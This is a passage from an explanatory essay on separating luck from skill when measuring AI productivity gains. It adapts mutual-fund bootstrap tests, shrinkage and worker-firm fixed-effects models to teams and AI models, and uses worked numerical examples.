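R_it is the return of fund *i* in month *t*, R_ft is the return on Treasury bills, and R_Mt is the return on the whole market. The other three factors are the returns of small companies minus large ones (SMB), of companies whose share prices are low relative to book value minus those whose prices are high (HML), and of recent winners minus recent losers (MOM). The coefficients b, s, h and m measure the fund's exposure to each factor, and e is what remains unexplained that month. The constant a_i is the fund's excess return, the average return that its exposures do not explain.

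For example, suppose a fund beats Treasury bills by 12% a year while the market beats them by 8%. If the fund's market exposure, b, is 1.25 and its other exposures are zero, an index bought partly with borrowed money would have beaten bills by 10%. The fund's excess return is therefore 2%, rather than the 4% by which it beat the market.

The t-statistic divides this estimate by its standard error. In the data from *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010), the average standard error was about 3.4% a year, which gives our fund a t-statistic of only 0.6. Researchers rank funds by t-statistic because short-lived and risky funds have the noisiest excess returns and would otherwise fill both the top and bottom of the list.

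For AI, teams or individual users take the place of funds, and expected output given the difficulty of the tasks takes the place of the market:

log output of team *i* in week *t* = c_i + d × task difficulty_it + g_i × AI_it + error

Here c_i is the team's fixed effect, AI_it equals 1 in weeks when the team has the AI, and g_i is the team's own gain from it. The analyst tests g_i the way an economist tests a fund's excess return.

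### The best of 200 records

For a single record chosen in advance, a t-statistic of 2.75 is strong evidence, since luck alone produces one that high less than once in 300 tries. For the best of 200 records it is just what we should expect if nobody has any skill. These figures assume independent records with normally distributed luck:

| Number of records | Average t-statistic of the best | Level the best exceeds 5% of the time |
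|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.57 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.88 |

If AI had no effect on any of the 200 teams, and each team's measured gain had a standard error of 5%, the best team would typically show a gain of about 14%. There would be a 99% chance that at least one team had a t-statistic above 2.

Simulations with real fund returns give similar numbers. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, took 186 funds and removed all skill from their returns. The highest t-statistic averaged 2.78 when every fund had five full years of data, and 3.06 when some had as few as eight months.

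### Simulating a world without skill

The table's assumptions do not hold for real funds. Kosowski and colleagues rejected a normal distribution for about half of their funds, many funds own the same shares, and their records differ in length. Economists therefore build the distribution of luck out of the funds' own returns, using a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples at random from the data they already have. Fama and French proceeded as follows:

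1. Run the regression for every fund and save its excess return and t-statistic.
2. Subtract each fund's estimated excess return from all its monthly returns. Every fund now has an excess return of exactly zero, but keeps its ups and downs.
3. Draw 273 months at random from the 273 months in the data, putting each month back after drawing it, so that some months appear several times and others never.
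4. Run all the regressions again on the drawn months, and sort the new t-statistics from lowest to highest. Any high values are due to luck.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 10,000 simulated rankings.
6. Compare the upper percentiles of the real ranking with the same percentiles of the simulated ones.

The 95th percentile is the t-statistic that only the top 5% of funds exceed. For 3,156 US funds from 1984 to 2006, the four-factor results were:

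| Returns | Real 95th percentile | Average simulated 95th percentile | Simulations below the real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fund fees | 2.05 | 1.72 | 89% |
| After fund fees | 1.53 | 1.72 | 24% |

Before fees, the best funds did better than luck alone would usually produce, and the worst funds did worse. Fama and French take this as evidence that there are both good and bad managers. After fees, the top funds looked slightly worse than they would if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the data, but about 90% of the simulations produced a better result at the 90th percentile.

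To run this test on 200 teams, an analyst would estimate each team's gain g_i, subtract it from that team's output in the weeks with AI, and redraw the weeks many times. The subtraction sets the AI's effect to zero for every team in the simulated data. If the upper percentiles of the gains in the real data are higher than in nearly all the simulations, luck does not explain the best teams' results.

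Two other explanations would remain. The first is that the AI helps every team by the same amount, say 5%, which moves the whole ranking up, including its top. To find out whether some teams gain more than others, the analyst should subtract only the difference between each team's gain and the average gain, so that every simulated team keeps the average gain. The second is a selection effect. If a team's work became easier when the AI arrived, in some way the difficulty measure misses, the team will show a lasting gain that redrawing can't remove.

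### Why two bootstraps gave opposite answers

Kosowski and colleagues (2006) concluded that a sizable minority of managers pick stocks well enough to more than cover their costs. Among 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns, they expected nine to show an excess return above 10% a year by luck, and found 29. Fama and French used a similar method on similar data but concluded that few managers cover their costs.

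The main technical difference is in step 3. Kosowski and colleagues redrew each fund's unexplained returns separately and left the market's history as it was. Fama and French drew whole months, so each simulation used the same months for all funds and the market.

This matters because funds tend to get lucky together. If fifty funds own a share that rises sharply, all fifty look skilled at once. Drawing each fund's months separately removes this shared luck from the simulations, so the upper percentiles barely vary from one simulation to the next, and ordinary shared luck in the real data looks like skill. Kosowski and colleagues checked that their results held when luck was correlated among funds, but Fama and French object that Kosowski and colleagues never drew the funds' returns and the market's returns from the same months.

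The studies also differed in which funds they included and in the period they covered. Fama and French changed these features one at a time, which shows how much of the evidence for skill depends on each. The last column again refers to the 95th percentile after fees:

| How months are drawn | Funds included | Period | Simulations below the real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each fund | At least 60 months of returns | 1975–2002 | over 99% |
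| Together for all funds | At least 60 months of returns | 1975–2002 | 82% |
| Together for all funds | At least 8 months after reaching $5 million | 1975–2002 | 68% |
| Together for all funds | At least 8 months after reaching $5 million | 1984–2006 | 24% |

The change in time period makes the largest difference. Fama and French suggest that skilled managers may have left for hedge funds or become hard to find among many mediocre newcomers, or that the older data are less reliable.

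In *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) ran both bootstraps on the same British funds from 1998 to 2008 to remove the differences in data. Before management fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck by Kosowski and colleagues' method, and all failed by Fama and French's. After fees, the average manager did not outperform under either method.

Harvey and Liu tested the methods on artificial data, which they built from real returns so that they knew which funds had skill. They found a fault in each method.

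The method of Kosowski and colleagues detects skill too often. When the data contained no skill, a test that should have given false alarms 5% of the time gave them between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on the percentile. In a larger sample covering 1984 to 2018, a test that should have given them 10% of the time did so about 40% of the time at some percentiles. Fixing this required drawing the market's returns from the same months as the funds' unexplained returns, as Fama and French had argued. Drawing the funds' unexplained returns together was not enough on its own.

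The Fama and French method often fails to detect real skill. A fund with 23 months of data may have only 11 in a random draw of months from the whole period. A regression with five coefficients and 11 observations can easily produce a huge t-statistic by chance, and enough of these make the simulated upper percentiles too high for the actual funds to exceed. When Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds a substantial excess return, the original method detected that skill existed at most 15% of the time, using a test meant to allow 10% false alarms.

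They propose drawing the same months for all funds but including only funds with at least 60 months of data. This raised power to 22%. To discard fewer funds, they also propose keeping those with at least 12 months of data and deleting implausible t-statistics from each simulation, which removed about 15 of 2,876 funds per simulation. With these corrections, the evidence for skill is stronger than in one of the two original studies and weaker than in the other.

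Even 22% is low, because the few skilled funds are hard to distinguish from the many unskilled ones that got lucky. In the simulations with 60 months of data, the best t-statistic averaged 2.94 among skilled funds and 2.65 among unskilled funds. A company that tests its AI teams this way should not read a failed test as proof that no team benefits. It should also draw the same weeks for every team, because holidays and deadlines affect them all.

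### How many of the winners were lucky

A bootstrap of the whole ranking can establish that somebody has skill, but not how many people do. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimate the number. Suppose we test every fund at a 10% significance level, so that a fund with no excess return has a 5% chance of looking significantly good and a 5% chance of looking significantly bad. Then

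share truly skilled = share that looks significantly good − π₀ × 0.05

where π₀ is the share of all funds whose true excess return is zero. In their illustration, π₀ is 75% and 5.6% of funds look significantly good. Luck accounts for 0.75 × 5% = 3.75%, which leaves about 1.8% with real skill. Two out of three apparent stars were just lucky.

The estimate of π₀ uses each fund's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the true excess return were zero. For funds whose true excess return is zero, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while funds with a large excess return in either direction have p-values close to 0. Nearly all the high p-values therefore belong to the zero group. Suppose 60 of our 200 teams have p-values above 0.6. That range should hold about 40% of the zero group, so the whole group has about 60/0.4 = 150 teams. We would expect 7.5 of these to look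 like significant winners by luck. If 20 of the 200 teams look like significant winners, about 12 or 13 of them really gained from the AI, though we can't tell which.

Among 2,076 US funds from 1975 to 2006, Barras and colleagues estimated that 75.4% had zero excess return after costs, 24.0% had a negative one, and 0.6% had a positive one, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before fund expenses, 9.6% had a positive excess return, so expenses absorbed most of what good managers earned.

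The method probably puts too many funds in the zero group. In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) ran simulations in which some funds had true excess returns of plus or minus 2% a year. The method classed 65% of those funds as zero. Returns are so noisy that a fund with modest skill often has a high p-value. The problem could be worse with AI. If most teams gain 3% or 4% and the standard error is 5%, the method will put most of them in the zero group, although nearly all of them gain something.

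### How much of a good record to believe

Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, because the luck that helped produce them does not recur. This is regression to the mean. Shrinkage allows for it in advance by pulling each noisy estimate towards the group average:

shrunk estimate = group average + *w* × (measured value − group average)

*w* = σ² / (σ² + *s*²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of true values across the group, and *s* is the standard error of one measurement. The weight *w* is the share of the variation in measured values that comes from lasting differences.

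Fama and French estimate that true excess returns before fees have an average of about zero and a standard deviation of 1.25% a year. With the typical standard error of 3.4%, the weight on a fund's measured excess return is 1.25²/(1.25² + 3.4²) = 0.12. An investor who sees a measured excess return of 10% a year should therefore expect a true one of 1.2%. The remaining 88% of the variation in measured returns is noise. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites earlier research that put this share at about 92%, and reports that findings by the finance scholar Bradford Cornell were consistent with that figure.

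A company can apply the same formula to its teams. Suppose 40 teams adopt an AI, and their measured gains average 5% with a variance of 80. If each team's gain has a standard error of 8 percentage points, sampling error accounts for 8² = 64 of that variance. The variance of the true gains is then about 16, so the weight is 16/80 = 0.2.

| Team | Measured gain | Shrunk estimate | Shrunk estimate with four times the data |
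|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +25% | +9% | +15% |
| Average | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| Worst | −15% | +1% | −5% |

The last column assumes that the measured gains stay the same as more data come in, although they would probably move towards the average. Based on the first set of data, the company should not take the AI away from its worst team, because the best guess is that even this team gains slightly. If the assumed spread of true gains is right, the best team's shrunk estimate needs no further correction for the team having been picked as the best of 40.

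Regression to the mean can also make an AI with no effect appear to help or harm a team. Managers often send help to teams that have just had a bad quarter. If a team's output was 15% below expectation and typically only a fifth of such a gap persists, the team will probably be 3% below expectation in the next quarter, even without any help. An AI introduced between the two quarters would seem to have added 12 percentage points. If the company had instead given the AI to teams that had just done unusually well, it would have seemed to lower their output.

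One test of skill is whether past winners keep winning. Luck in one period does not carry over to the next, so persistence would be good evidence of skill. A lack of persistence is weaker evidence against skill than it seems, because with a weight of 0.12, two equally long records of the same fund would correlate at only 0.12 even if skill never changed. Fama and French criticize persistence tests because rankings based on short periods mostly sort funds by noise.

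Findings on whether managers' excess returns persist are mixed. Kosowski and colleagues found that they did among the top tenth of managers. Barras and colleagues selected funds each year while limiting the expected share of lucky ones, and their portfolio earned an excess return of 1.45% a year between 1980 and 2006. An earlier version of Fama and French's study, quoted by the investing website Evidence Investor, found that persistence was temporary and largely disappeared after 1992.

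Success can also make a skilled fund's later results worse. The economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green theorized that investors put money into successful funds until the funds become too large to do well. Consistent with this, Barras and colleagues found that among the funds that attracted the most new money, 18% were skilled over the five years up to that point, but only 2.4% over the next five. Similarly, a manager may give the hardest projects to the most successful team using AI. The team's output will then fall even if the AI helps as much as before, and the AI will seem less helpful unless the analyst measures task difficulty well.

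### Where the comparison with funds breaks down

Measuring task difficulty well is much harder than measuring the market. Investors can look up last month's market return and buy the market cheaply through an index fund, but there is no such published figure for how much a team should have produced. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with actual task times, which left nearly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. If the forecasts are too pessimistic for the kind of work a team does with AI, the error becomes part of the AI's measured gain.

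Even in finance, the choice of benchmark can change the conclusion. Huang, Asteriou and Pouliot (2020), in *A reappraisal of luck versus skill in the cross-section*, repeated Fama and French's analysis for the same years with a model that lets a fund's exposures vary with market conditions. Under this model, some funds appeared to have done very well after costs. When Huang and colleagues extended the data to 2018, performance after costs was poor again.

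In finance, it is also reasonable to assume that excess returns average about zero before costs, because any active investor's gain relative to the market is another's loss. AI, however, can help or harm every team at once, so the average gain has to be estimated from other evidence, preferably a randomized trial. The methods used on funds then help to judge how far particular teams differ from that average.

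Teams also produce fewer outcomes to measure than funds do. Funds in Fama and French's full sample had 112 months of returns on average, whereas a team that adopted an AI a year ago has 12 months of results, and a team with long projects may have finished only three or four of them. Weekly counts give more observations, but these are not independent, because a difficult project can depress output for many weeks in a row. Few teams would meet Harvey and Liu's 60-month requirement, and proving that one team benefits could take years.

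The regression used on fund managers treats skill as constant, but the model behind an AI assistant can change within weeks. Participants in the eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues received two new models before it ended. A five-year average of a team's gain from AI would therefore combine different models and would not measure the gain from any model still on sale. The analyst can estimate a separate gain for each model, though with less data for each, and then shrink these estimates towards their common average. Shrinking helps only if the models are similar enough for the average to be informative.

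### Missing failures and the number of attempts

All these methods assume that the data include the funds that failed. Blake and colleagues distinguish survivorship bias, which arises when a database contains only the funds that still exist at the end, from look-ahead bias, which arises when the analyst includes only funds that lasted a minimum time, as the 60-month rule does. In the data of Kosowski and colleagues, funds that survived a full five-year period earned about 0.2 percentage points a year more than all funds did. Fund companies can also start funds privately and open only the successful ones to the public, which adds those funds' good early returns to the data. Fama and French guard against this by counting a fund's returns only after it has reached $5 million in assets.

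Companies can overlook failed AI projects in the same ways. A survey of teams that still use an AI after a year leaves out those that gave up on it. If a vendor runs five pilots of an AI that does nothing, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and publishes only the best one, the gain it reports will average about 12%. Readers can allow for this only if they know there were five pilots.

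The number of attempts matters even when every reported success is genuine. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

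If each group counts as one problem solved or advanced, the success rate is 372/4,000, or about 9%. Without the denominator, the same manuscripts could have come from a model that succeeds nine times in ten or one that succeeds once in a hundred. A mathematician needs to know the success rate when deciding whether to give the model a new problem. The 9% figure is a guide only for problems like those OpenAI chose, and it does not measure uplift, which depends on how many of those problems mathematicians would have solved without the model.

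Failed attempts also add to the computing time per result. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about three hours of computing on average, measured in terms of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took equally long, each group of results required about 4,000 × 3/372 = 32 hours.

A large number of attempts can cast doubt on a fund's record, but it does not make a proof doubtful. If 372 of 4,000 teams showed a significant gain from AI at the 5% level, luck alone could account for about 200 of them. Luck does not produce hundreds of correct proofs of research problems, and a proof is still correct no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve. The number of attempts matters for estimating how often the model will succeed again.

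Repeated attempts at one problem have a similar effect. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20. Both numbers describe the same ability, so a reported success rate needs to include the number of attempts allowed.

OpenAI's earlier announcements differ in how much they disclose. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results and put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took to be the cost of each one. He also noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution. If nine attempts had failed for every one that succeeded, each result would have cost about $20,000.

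OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), by contrast, describes running a model on all ten problems of a challenge set by outside mathematicians. Since OpenAI did not choose the problems and attempted every one, readers could count the failures as well as the successes. A company can get the same protection by listing all its AI pilots and the outcome it will measure in each before they start, then reporting on the whole list.

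## Following managers and models from one team to another

Even when tests indicate that a team's record is not due to luck, it can be unclear who deserves the credit. If one manager has run a successful team for ten years, the manager may be excellent, or the team may be one that would do well under any manager. The records contain only the sum of the person effect and the team effect. A larger person effect and an equally smaller team effect would fit the data just as well, so another ten years of records would not help. An AI model that one team has used since the team was formed poses the same problem.

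The solution is to study movers, people observed in more than one team or firm. Labour economists developed this method to learn whether some firms pay well or just employ people who would earn a lot anywhere.

### Three workers and two firms

Suppose these are the hourly wages of three workers:

| Worker | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | $40 at firm A | $40 at firm A |
| Dev | $25 at firm A | $20 at firm B |
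| Eva | $25 at firm B | $25 at firm B |

Carla earns $40 at firm A, 60% more than the $25 Eva earns at firm B. From their wages alone, we can't tell whether firm A pays 60% more for the same work, Carla's work is worth 60% more, or some mixture of the two is true. Dev's wages let us separate these explanations because he worked at both firms and earned 25% more at A. If that premium applies to everyone, Carla would earn $32 at firm B and Eva would earn $31.25 at firm A.

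In year 1 the average wage was $32.50 at firm A and $25 at firm B, a gap of 30%. We can now split the ratio of 1.30 into two factors, 1.25 × 1.04. Firm A pays 25% more for the same person, and its workers would earn 4% more than Eva on average even at firm B. This split applies a premium estimated from one mover to two people who never moved, so it depends on the premium being the same for all three. If Eva later joined firm A and earned only $27, we would have to doubt the calculation.

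### The worker-and-firm model

In 1999 the economists John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis turned this comparison into a regression, known as AKM after their initials. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, write it as

Y_it = α_i + ψ_j(i,t) + X_it·β + U_it

Y_it is the logarithm of worker *i*'s wage in period *t*, α_i is a constant for the worker, and ψ_j(i,t) is a constant for the firm that employs the worker in that period. X_it covers things that change over time, such as experience, and U_it is a temporary shock. The equation is the additive model of output from the first section, with wages in place of output and no term for the match. Abowd and McKinney (2023), in *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research*, point out that before economists used equations of this form, statisticians first applied them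 to dairy farming, where the cow took the place of the worker and the bull that sired her took the place of the firm.

The regression can estimate only differences between firms. Adding 0.1 to every worker's constant and subtracting 0.1 from every firm's would leave all predicted wages unchanged, so analysts set one firm's constant, or the average firm constant, to zero.

They also need moves that link the firms, though the link can be indirect. If nobody has moved between firms 1 and 2, but some workers have moved between 1 and 3 and others between 2 and 3, the analyst can compare 1 and 2 by subtracting the difference between 2 and 3 from the difference between 1 and 3. A connected set is a group of firms in which moves link every firm to every other, directly or through a chain. To find one, the analyst starts with any worker and adds every firm that employed her, then everyone who worked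 at those firms, then every other firm that employed them, until the group stops growing. The constants of firms in separate sets have no common baseline, so comparing them is meaningless. Analysts usually keep only the largest connected set, which leaves out some small firms.

One German study covered 16 million workers and 1.5 million workplaces. With so many constants to estimate, a common approach is to alternate between two simple averages:

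1. Set every firm's constant to zero.
2. Set each worker's constant to the average of the worker's log wages minus the current constants of the firms that paid them.
3. Set each firm's constant to the average of the log wages it paid minus the current constants of the workers who received them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. If the equation includes experience or similar variables, re-estimate β in each round by ordinary regression.

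For Carla, Dev and Eva, the first round estimates firm A's premium at only 8%, because Carla's and Eva's own averages initially account for all of their pay. The estimate rises to 13% in the second round, 17% in the third and 24.5% in the tenth, approaching 25%.

The key assumption is exogenous mobility, which means that people's moves are unrelated to temporary shocks to their pay. Able workers can still tend to move to high-paying firms, because the constants absorb lasting differences between workers and between firms. But the assumption fails if workers leave a firm because they had a bad year there. Suppose Dev normally earned $28 at firm A and left after a poor year had cut his pay to $25. Firm A's true premium is then 40%, so the estimate of 25% is too low.

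In the German data, earnings did not dip just before people changed jobs, which is reassuring. Evidence from Sweden is more mixed. According to Bonhomme and colleagues, an additive model describes the spread of wages there reasonably well, but some workers gain more from certain firms than others do, past employers affect current pay, and the assumption of exogenous mobility fails.

### Executives who changed firms

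In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) used the same idea to measure what top executives add to a company. They searched records of large US companies from 1969 to 1999 for executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. They found just over 500 such executives, at about 600 firms. Of these, 117 moved from one chief executive job to another, and 63% of those moves were to a different industry.

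For each outcome, they ran a regression with a constant for each firm, each year and each executive who had moved, along with measures such as firm size. The regression could not have separated the constant of an executive who never left from the firm's. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of variation explained after a deduction for the number of constants.

| Outcome | Without executives | With executives |
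|---|---|---|
| Investment | 91% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Interest coverage | 31% | 41% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 72% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |

Executives differed widely. One at the 75th percentile raised a firm's return on assets by about 3 percentage points, while one at the 25th percentile lowered it by about as much.

If these constants reflect the executives, they should carry over from one employer to the next. Bertrand and Schoar therefore compared each executive's unexplained results at the two firms. For each extra point of return on assets at the first firm, the second firm had 0.31 extra points after the executive arrived. When they pretended that the executive had arrived three years early and looked only at the years before the real arrival, the figure was 0.02, so the second firm had not already been heading in that direction.

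But a board that wants to buy competitors may hire an executive known for acquisitions and wait for her to arrive before starting. The acquisitions would then follow her arrival and fit her record, even though the board had decided on them before hiring her. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge this and say they do not hope to estimate a causal effect, since nobody assigns executives to firms at random.

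### Deaths, retirements and shuffled careers

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that when executives left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans, the firm's policies changed no more than usual. An earlier version, which Small (2011) introduced on a Harvard Law School forum in *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 firms. It counted deaths, health problems and, in some analyses, ordinary retirements as such departures, and found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after them.

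After other departures, policies did change by unusually large amounts, especially where the board probably had a wider choice of successors. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that executives do influence policy, but in directions the board expects when it hires them. They also conclude that executives do not carry a style from one employer to another, which directly contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

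Deaths are good evidence because they are hard to plan, but they do not completely isolate the executive's effect. If a board replaces the late chief executive with someone similar, policy will stay the same even if each of them determined it. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, look at share prices instead and find that many chief executives' deaths move them sharply. They infer that shareholders thought some of the deceased were adding value and others were overpaid or ill-suited to the job. Investors could be wrong about particular people, but it would be odd for prices to move so sharply if chief executives were interchangeable.

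In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and mostly got weaker results. They then reassigned the executives at random to firms where they had never worked, and these fictional careers "explained" company policy about as well as the real ones did.

Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, replies that this test can mislead. In simulations where people made a difference but few of them moved, shuffling their careers often left the model's explanatory power unchanged. He recommends running the same shuffle on an artificial outcome that contains known person effects, to learn how large a drop to expect. His simulations also show that when several people share one outcome, such as a company's profit, the estimated person effects are too small, increasingly so as more people share it.

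### How much of the chief-executive effect is noise

A separate line of research compares successive chief executives of the same company to estimate how much of the variation in profits is associated with who was in charge. The usual estimate is about 15%. In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza obtained 17.7%. When he replaced every profit figure with a random number and reran the analysis, the chief executives still appeared to explain 13.3%. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

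This happens because, in *n* observations of pure noise, each additional constant explains 1/*n* of the variation on average. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 3,627 chief executives, 1,399 firms and 20,348 yearly results. Adding the executives to a regression that already included the firms meant 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 more constants. These should explain 2,228/20,348, or 11%, of the variation in pure noise, and the simulations gave 11.0%.

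Their figure for real profits was 18.0%, but they object to subtracting the whole noise figure from it. Random numbers are all noise, whereas firms, industries, years and executives account for more than half of the variation in real profits. Their published sums of squares suggest that chance contributes about 6 of the 18 points, which leaves 12. Adjusted R² makes a similar correction and gives 13.0% for the real data and zero for the random numbers. A multilevel model, which treats the executives' effects as draws from a common distribution, gives 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random numbers.

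Quigley and Graffin have the stronger argument on the arithmetic. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about luck, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method one uses. His earlier random numbers were independent from year to year, but luck in business can last. If oil prices stay high throughout a chief executive's five years at a drilling company, both adjusted R² and the multilevel model will include the boom in her estimated effect. Comparing successive executives at one firm cannot rule this out. Following an executive to a second firm is a better test, unless the same boom lifts both firms.

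### Too few movers

Economists mostly use the AKM model to divide up the variance of log pay:

variance of pay = variance of worker effects + variance of firm effects + 2 × covariance + variance of shocks

The covariance measures sorting. It is positive if workers who would earn more anywhere tend to work at firms that pay more. When few people move, the formula overstates the firms' part and understates sorting, an error called limited-mobility bias. It arises as follows:

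1. The evidence on how two firms differ comes from people who moved between them, directly or along a chain.
2. Each mover's change in pay includes some luck. With *m* movers, the luck left in their average change has variance *s*²/*m*, where *s*² is the variance for one mover.
3. This luck passes into the firm's estimated effect. Across many firms the errors average out to zero, but their squares do not, so the estimated effects vary more than the true ones.
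4. If luck makes a firm's effect too high, the effects of those who stayed there come out too low by the same amount, because the two must still add up to their pay. This creates a false negative relation between good firms and good workers.

Dev's case illustrates steps 3 and 4 on a small scale. Suppose he had bad luck at firm B and earned $18 there instead of $20. That would inflate the estimate of firm A's premium to 39% and lower the estimate of what Carla could earn at firm B from $32 to $28.80.

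In this invented example, the true variance of firm effects is 0.010, the true covariance is 0.005, and one mover's luck has a variance of 0.040. Each firm's movers link it to a large firm whose effect is known precisely.

| Movers per firm | Variance added by luck | Measured variance of firm effects | Measured covariance for stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.020 | −0.005 |
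| 1 | 0.040 | 0.050 | −0.035 |

With four movers per firm, firms seem to matter twice as much as they do, and good workers seem to avoid good firms. Data on a million more people who never change jobs would not correct these errors.

The published corrections are large. In *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2020) studied the United States and several European countries. In five countries, correction lowered the share of pay variance due to firm effects from 12–24% to 5–17%. The share due to sorting was negative in three of the five before correction and positive in all five afterwards, at 4–13%.

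One way to correct the bias is to estimate how much luck the data contain, calculate how much variance it added, and subtract that. The simplest version assumes luck is equally variable for everyone. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, drop that assumption and estimate the luck in each observation from a regression that leaves that observation out. In one of their samples, the uncorrected variance of firm effects was 0.0304. Leaving out one year of a person's pay at a time lowered it only to 0.0296, while leaving out the person's whole time at a firm lowered it to 0.0243. Leaving out a single year probably corrects less because luck in pay lasts from year to year, so the remaining years of the same job contain much of the same luck.

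Abowd and McKinney prefer to apply shrinkage to the worker and firm effects from the start, although their version cannot directly estimate the covariance between the two. Analysts can also check how serious the bias is by discarding movers at random and seeing how the estimates change. In German data, the correlation between worker and firm effects was low or negative in small samples and clearly positive in the full sample.

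The bias matters less when an analyst compares the average effect of two large groups of firms, because the errors tend to cancel.

### When the moves do not add up

*Do Firm Effects Add Up?* (Huang, Lamadon and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that more movers would not solve. The estimated difference between two firms is a weighted average over all the chains of moves that link them, and most chains pass through other firms. Suppose people who move directly from a hospital to a bank gain 10%. Others gain 20% moving from the hospital to a consultancy, and a third group loses 5% moving from the consultancy to the bank. The indirect route then adds up to 15%, compared with 10% for the direct one. The regression estimate falls somewhere in between and may not match the change that any mover experienced.

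Huang and colleagues prove that the difference between two firms' effects describes the average pay change of people who actually move between them if and only if every chain of moves linking the two firms gives the same total pay change. In wage records from the Italian region of Veneto for 1999 and 2001, very few of the estimated differences put any weight on direct moves between the two firms. On average, 90.3% of the weight fell on chains that included at least one firm outside both firms' industries. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all chains give the same total.

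Reading the differences as causal effects requires further assumptions, the most important being that the people who make a given move would gain the same from it as others would. No data on moves can test these assumptions. The usual graphs of pay before and after a move can also show no sign of a problem when different chains give very different estimates. As a partial remedy, Huang and colleagues propose using only chains through comparable firms, which gave noticeably different estimates in the Veneto data.

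### Teams that switch models

The same equation can be written for AI, with a team in the worker's place and an AI model in the firm's:

log output of team *j* in month *t* = c_j + m_k(j,t) + δ_t + d × task difficulty_jt + error

Here c_j is the team's constant, m_k(j,t) is the effect of the AI model *k* that the team uses that month, and δ_t is a constant for the month. A model counts as a mover when teams switch to or from it. This approach extrapolates from research on wages and is not an established way to evaluate AI. Its value depends on how well the assumptions from that research hold for AI.

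Suppose a company has five teams and five AI models, and that all the teams' tasks stay equally difficult:

| Team | First quarter | Second quarter | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Model P | Model P | +2% |
| Claims | Model P | Model Q | +10% |
| Design | Model Q | Model R | −1% |
| Legal | Model S | Model S | +2% |
| Research | Model S | Model T | +6% |

Accounts and Legal kept their models, so their 2% growth shows what the new quarter did by itself. Treating small percentages as if they add up, the company can work out the following:

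| Comparison | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q against P | Claims' change minus Accounts' | +8% |
| R against Q | Design's change minus Accounts' | −3% |
| R against P | Both of the above, added | +5% |
| T against S | Research's change minus Legal's | +4% |
| P, Q or R against S or T | None | Unknown |
| Any model against no AI | None | Unknown |

P, Q and R form one connected set, and S and T form another. If Legal switched from S to P in the third quarter, the switch would join the two sets and make all five models comparable with one another. To estimate uplift over no AI, the company can treat "no AI" as a sixth model, but it needs at least one team that worked without AI in one period and with one of these models in another.

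The estimate for R against P has the weakness that Huang and colleagues identified, because no team switched from P to R. The 5% combines what Claims gained from one switch with what Design lost from another, and lawyers or accountants might get quite different results.

### When everyone gets the new model at once

Suppose the company replaces Q with R for every team on July 1. Each team's output changes by the difference between the models plus the effect of anything else that is different about July, such as holidays, a new product or a hiring freeze. Because no team kept Q, the effect of R cannot be separated from the constant for July, just as a manager's effect cannot be separated from the effect of a firm the manager never leaves. Data from a thousand teams would give a very precise estimate of the sum of the two effects, but not of either one alone.

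The vendor can cause this problem without the company noticing by updating the model for all customers on the same day and keeping its name. The company can avoid the problem by leaving some teams on the old model for a few months, or by switching some teams from R to Q and others from Q to R. Suppose every team improves by 2% in July regardless of model, and R is 4% better than Q. Teams switching to R then gain 6%, and teams switching to Q lose 2%. Those changes differ by 8 percentage points, and half of that is R's 4% advantage.

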